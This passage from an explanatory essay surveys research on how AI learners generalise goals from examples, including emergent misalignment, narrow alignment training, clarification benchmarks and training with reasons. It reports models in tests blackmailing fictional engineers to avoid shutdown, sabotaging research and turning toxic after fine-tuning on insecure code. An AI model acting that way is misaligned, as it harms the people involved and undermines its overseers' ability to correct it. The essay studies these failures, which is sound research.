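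The original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both strongly favoured the rule about positive and negative reviews. They differed on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The original tended to rely on superficial features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while the instruction-trained version relied more on meaning.

These preferences were hard to change. The version trained to follow instructions applied the less standard rule to 31% of the test items, averaged across the tasks. Replacing half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only this rule raised the figure to 52%. A learner that discarded every rule contradicted by an example, and applied the remaining rule accurately, would have reached 100% after one such example. Si and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may partly have used the examples to recognise a task it already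 knew.

GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its preferences are weak evidence about theirs. Later models are better at finding rules. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, found that a language model that searched through possible rules performed about as well as people, and much better than one asked to write a program directly. But when two rules fit all the examples, searching for a rule that fits can't determine which one the teacher meant.

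Models can sometimes meet requirements that a person has left unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with instructions instead of demonstrations, using GPT-4o, o3-mini and a version of Llama. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For example, they often put a summary at the beginning of an answer without being asked. But leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Users may not notice when a model's defaults differ from what they want.

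### When a lesson spreads too far

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that very narrow training can change a model's behaviour much more widely. After they fine-tuned language models on code containing security holes, the models also behaved in toxic ways when given general prompts, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, so both the code and its apparent purpose mattered.

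In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Like a child's examples of "fep" used for Dalmatians, the coding examples fit both a narrow meaning, "write insecure code", and a much wider one, "harm the user". The size principle strongly favours the narrow meaning. Even if the wide one covered only twice as many situations, ten examples would favour the narrow one by 1,024 (2^10) to 1.

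Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't apply the size principle. It makes the answers in the training data more probable given their prompts, without accounting for why all the prompts were about code. Also becoming hostile when someone asks for a recipe doesn't raise the model's training loss, because none of the examples ask for recipes. Both the narrow and the broad meaning fit the data, so the result depends on the model's inductive bias.

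That bias seems to favour the wide meaning. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that changing the model's general persona is the easier solution to learn. Other researchers have identified internal features that represent personas and help cause the effect. A likely explanation is that the model has already learned from its original training text how a malicious character writes. Fine-tuning then only has to make that character more prominent, whereas to be malicious only in code, the model must also learn to limit the character to code.

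*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect also appears when researchers train only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to the network that can change a layer's output along only one direction. A very simple change can therefore be enough to produce the effect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere. They could also use the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. This supports the idea that the model's existing representations partly determine how it generalises from the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) pursues the same idea by studying which kinds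 of data the base model already represents as similar.

Even harmless examples can unexpectedly change the identity that a model adopts, as training on outdated bird names did in another experiment. A narrow reading of these examples is "use these names for birds", and a wider one is "be someone from the time when people used these names".

Some of the findings are less secure than they first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could make the models misaligned and then realign them repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on who or what judges the answers, and may partly reflect a general loss of ability.

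Minder and colleagues (2026) argue that purely narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and recommend mixing in harmless examples. These should make a model less likely to learn the wide meaning, because a model that is hostile to everyone would get many of them wrong. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a model *can* generalise too widely, but weaker evidence of how widely it would generalise in ordinary training.

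### When a lesson stays too narrow

By contrast, alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, often generalises poorly, according to Lindsey, who writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks, models behaved about the same whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

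In another example, models in tests blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, training on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail in those tests but didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits. Such training is equally consistent with the goals "behave well" and "behave well in scenarios like this".

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model to observe this kind of failure. They first trained it to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "A" and refused otherwise identical questions labelled "B", while Bob did the reverse. The model imitated each character about half the time.

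The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled "A". Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled "B" fell from 40% to zero. Rewarding correct answers had made the model imitate Alice, including her refusals. In a similar experiment with years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 didn't fix the model's poor performance on tasks from 2026 or 2027.

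Barzdukas and colleagues stress that this is an artificial case. Neither character answered every question, so training could not select a fully helpful one. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

Their mathematical model also helps explain how training can settle on one goal when two earn the same reward. In this model, each policy has a score η, and a softmax converts the scores into weights w, the shares of the time that the system follows each policy. If r is a policy's average reward and r̄ is the average over the whole mixture, training changes each score at the rate

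dη/dt = w(r − r̄)

Suppose the kitchen robot initially tries to lay the table 30% of the time, tries to empty the sink 20% of the time and does nothing the other 50%. In the original kitchen, trying to do either task moves the cup and earns a reward of 1, while doing nothing earns 0. By the time training has reduced doing nothing to 1%, the robot tries to lay the table about 82% of the time and to empty the sink about 17%. Training has turned a modest initial preference for laying the table into a strong one, even though both goals earned the same reward.

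Alignment training can sometimes carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Requiring the agents to improve several benchmarks at once may have helped, because a habit specific to one test would be less likely to succeed on the others.

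## How can a teacher make a few demonstrations pick out the intended goal?

The household robot watched a person move a cup from the sink to the table. It couldn't tell which of four goals the person had, but it could have asked the person.

### Asking

Suppose the robot is unsure whether the person cares only about cups or about all dishes, whether the dishes have to end up on the table or just out of the sink, and whether to do this every day or only once. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible goals. Asking "Only cups?" leaves four of them whatever the answer is, "On the table?" then leaves two, and "Every day?" leaves one. A robot that instead described one complete goal at a time and asked "Is it this?" would need up to seven questions, and 4.4 on average if the goals are equally likely.

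The robot can work out how useful a question is before asking it. If a share p of the equally likely goals would lead to a yes, the expected information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If all the goals on the list are equally likely, a yes-or-no question gives the most information on average, 1 bit, when it splits the list in half. Asking about one goal out of eight gives an average of only 0.54 bits.

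Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, turned this idea into a procedure for language models:

1. The model writes a varied list of solutions that fit the request so far.
2. It writes several possible questions.
3. For every solution on the list, it works out what the answer to each question would be.
4. It asks the question that splits the list most evenly, adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

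Models that chose questions this way were better at guessing an animal from yes/no answers, and at writing programs from vague descriptions, than models that just wrote a question. The advantage was smaller for the more capable models, and all the models tested are now old. In the animal game, treating the listed animals as equally likely worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which apparently didn't predict well which animal the user had in mind.

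The method works only if the intended goal is on the robot's list. If the person moved the cup to get at a blocked drain, all eight goals on the list are wrong, but the robot will still settle on one of them after three answers.

A learner can also waste its questions on the details of a single concept. Arbital considers the network that learned to recognise sunny days instead of tanks. To find the exact boundary of its concept, it might show the user random patterns of medium brightness and ask whether they are tanks. The user correctly says no each time, and the network narrows its concept to very bright pictures. These answers don't reveal the mistake, but a picture of a tank on a cloudy day would have revealed it immediately. To choose that picture, the network needed to identify a quite different concept that also fit its examples.

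A commenter on Arbital's page thought a fairly sophisticated system could already predict what a person would say about two rival classifications. If so, recognising the ambiguity is easier than getting the system to act on it.

### Do language models ask?

There is some evidence for the commenter's view. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When the models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification in about 5% of cases at most.

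Newer agents have a similar problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory, and made part of the instructions vague or left it out. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Instructions | Task completed | Completed within the rules | Estimate with answers to the agents' questions |
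|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so some tasks were left unfinished because the agent sensibly stopped to ask. The last column assumes that, with an answer, those agents would have done as well as they did with complete instructions. Even so, the improvement is limited because the agents seldom asked. When instructions were incomplete, they asked in about one in ten runs with three of the harnesses and about one in four with the fourth.

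The last row is the most worrying for anyone teaching a goal, because an agent that is missing a rule can finish the job without detecting a problem. An agent that can't determine what to produce at least has a reason to stop. The 0% is partly a result of the design, since the researchers judged agents by rules that the instructions didn't mention.

Agents do much better when they can ask questions and get answers. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete. With three attempts at each task, it completed 39% of them, and 81% when it could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. Questions also interrupt people, and the study found that GPT-5.2 asked too many while Gemini models asked too few.

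Stating an assumption and carrying on is a weaker substitute. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three agents that search for sources and write reports. Most often, the agents didn't notice that information was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption, and in three of four conditions these reports lost more quality than those where the agent had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents notice mainly the more serious gaps.

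Models can learn when to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about everything or ask vague questions. They had more success with training that rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent that asked first on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time.

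### Choosing examples

A teacher can prevent some of these questions by choosing better examples. In the toy world of round, red, large and wooden things, a learner that considers only conjunctions of features has 16 possible meanings for "dax" after seeing one large red wooden ball. Suppose the teacher means "round". If the second dax is a small blue plastic ball, size, colour and material can't matter, so only "round things" and "everything" remain. A large red wooden cube that is *not* a dax then rules out "everything".

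The order in which the teacher changes the features matters. If the second example had been a small blue plastic cube that isn't a dax, 15 of the 16 meanings would have remained, because any of the four features could have been the reason. The teacher can be more efficient by first changing all the irrelevant features together between two things that share the label, and then changing a single relevant feature to show where the label stops applying.

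The same approach works for goals. The person could repeat the kitchen scene with one difference, a second cup already on the table, and leave the first cup in the sink. That would rule out the goals of emptying the sink and copying the person's movement. Another scene with a cup but no plate on the table would distinguish "a cup on the table" from "a laid table". Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped the agent for the same reason. But somebody first had to notice that the coin was always at the end of the level, and a teacher can't design a contrast for a misunderstanding they haven't thought of.

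People do some of this naturally when they know that somebody is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first presented in 2016, in which 58 people moved through a grid to a goal. White tiles were safe, and each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some people played only for points. Others also knew that a partner would watch them and then have to use what the partner had learned on a different grid.

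The people who were only playing took efficient routes, which revealed little about tiles they didn't need to cross. Those who were teaching went out of their way to walk on safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked back and forth over them. On average, they made 1.38 returns to places they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the players. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the value of the tiles more accurately from the teaching routes, even though it wasn't designed to learn from a teacher.

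*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds this kind of teaching into the problem. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The person therefore benefits from acting in ways that inform the robot, and the robot benefits from working out what the person wants.

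### Trusting the teacher too much

If the robot knows that it has a careful teacher, it can also learn from what the teacher doesn't do. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere walks on it half the time, but a careful teacher always does, to show that it's allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both use the pavement. A robot that assumes it has a careful teacher will therefore conclude from seeing someone on the pavement that grass isn't allowed, which may be wrong if the person wasn't trying to teach.

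The robot starts out treating both rules as equally likely, then sees a person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, the probability that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes the person is a careful teacher, the probability falls to zero. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher therefore becomes certain on weak evidence, while one that makes the opposite mistake is only less certain than it could have been.

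Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players earn the same reward, a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a careful teacher never does better than a robot that takes a careful teacher literally. In their proof, they first note that a robot designed for ordinary people does at least as well with them as one that assumes they are careful teachers. Then, by definition, a careful teacher does at least as well with that same robot as an ordinary person does.

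They also tried both kinds of robot on the routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment. As expected, the trusting robot did worst with people who were only playing. Surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. About 30% of those people behaved more like players than like the model's ideal teacher, but simulations suggested that this only partly explained the result. It seems safer for the teacher to choose examples carefully and for the learner not to assume that the teacher has done so.

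### Keeping several goals in play

A learner can also put off choosing between goals. For example, a researcher can train several classifiers to fit the same labelled pictures while rewarding them for disagreeing about new, unlabelled ones. The pictures they disagree about show where the original labels allow more than one goal, and a person can label a few of these to choose between the classifiers.

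Stuart Armstrong discusses a similar approach in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose a system learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. If it is later given a picture of a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should produce two candidate goals, one based on faces and one based on words. Armstrong calls the general task *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do.

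It isn't obvious how many candidates to produce. Armstrong's example is pictures of two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could succeed by using any one of the curves. Armstrong suggests using the unlabelled pictures to decide. If many of them combine a zero with a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". But the system won't separate two features that always occur together in the unlabelled pictures too.

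The system may have to act before it knows which candidate goal is intended. Armstrong suggests combining the candidates conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first goal and 1 on the second, while another scores 40 on both. The first plan has the higher total score, 101 to 80, but the second has the higher total of natural logarithms, 7.4 to 4.6. With logarithms, the first plan's great success on one goal no longer makes up for its almost complete failure on the other.

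Conservative combination doesn't work when the goals are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. Their wishes could also be read as "high until a certain date, and low after that", and after that date no compromise between the two readings is possible. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless the person's behaviour hinted at it. That is sensible, but it relies on the kind of assumption about people that Armstrong and Mindermann argued a learner can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong also calls conservative combination a placeholder rather than a full method.

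Another cautious option, which Arbital suggests, is to look for a narrower boundary around the examples, even if it is more complicated. To check whether a concept is too wide, the learner could generate random instances of it and see whether they differ noticeably from the teacher's examples. The tank network would fail this check because random bright pictures would mostly lack tanks. Arbital reports no experiments testing these ideas.

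But a cautious learner can generalize too little. The narrowest conjunction that fits the first dax, "large, red, wooden and round", never includes anything it shouldn't, but it leaves out every other kind of ball. A robot that will only move this cup from this sink is safe in much the same way, but it won't help with any other cup or sink.

### Giving reasons

If the person says, "I need the sink empty so I can wash the salad," the robot can immediately work out which of the four goals is intended. It can also work out what to do with a pan or a bucket, which weren't in the demonstration. Informative sentences help word learners in a similar way, as they helped the students in Gillette and colleagues' study identify verbs.

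Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons also help an AI system learn to behave well. They used three fictional scenarios in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI in the examples refused in both cases, so adding more demonstrations would probably have helped less than explaining the refusals better.

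They then tried training data that looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples with reasons. Training on advice also led to better behaviour in a broader audit. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

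Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were designed around the blackmail test. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

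These results are good evidence that explanations can help training carry over to new situations, but not that one explained example is enough. Even the advice data contained millions of tokens, and the models had already learned a great deal about ethics from ordinary text. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

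A model might also learn to recite the reasons without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is somewhat reassuring. But the trained models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so they had not fully adopted the character the documents described.
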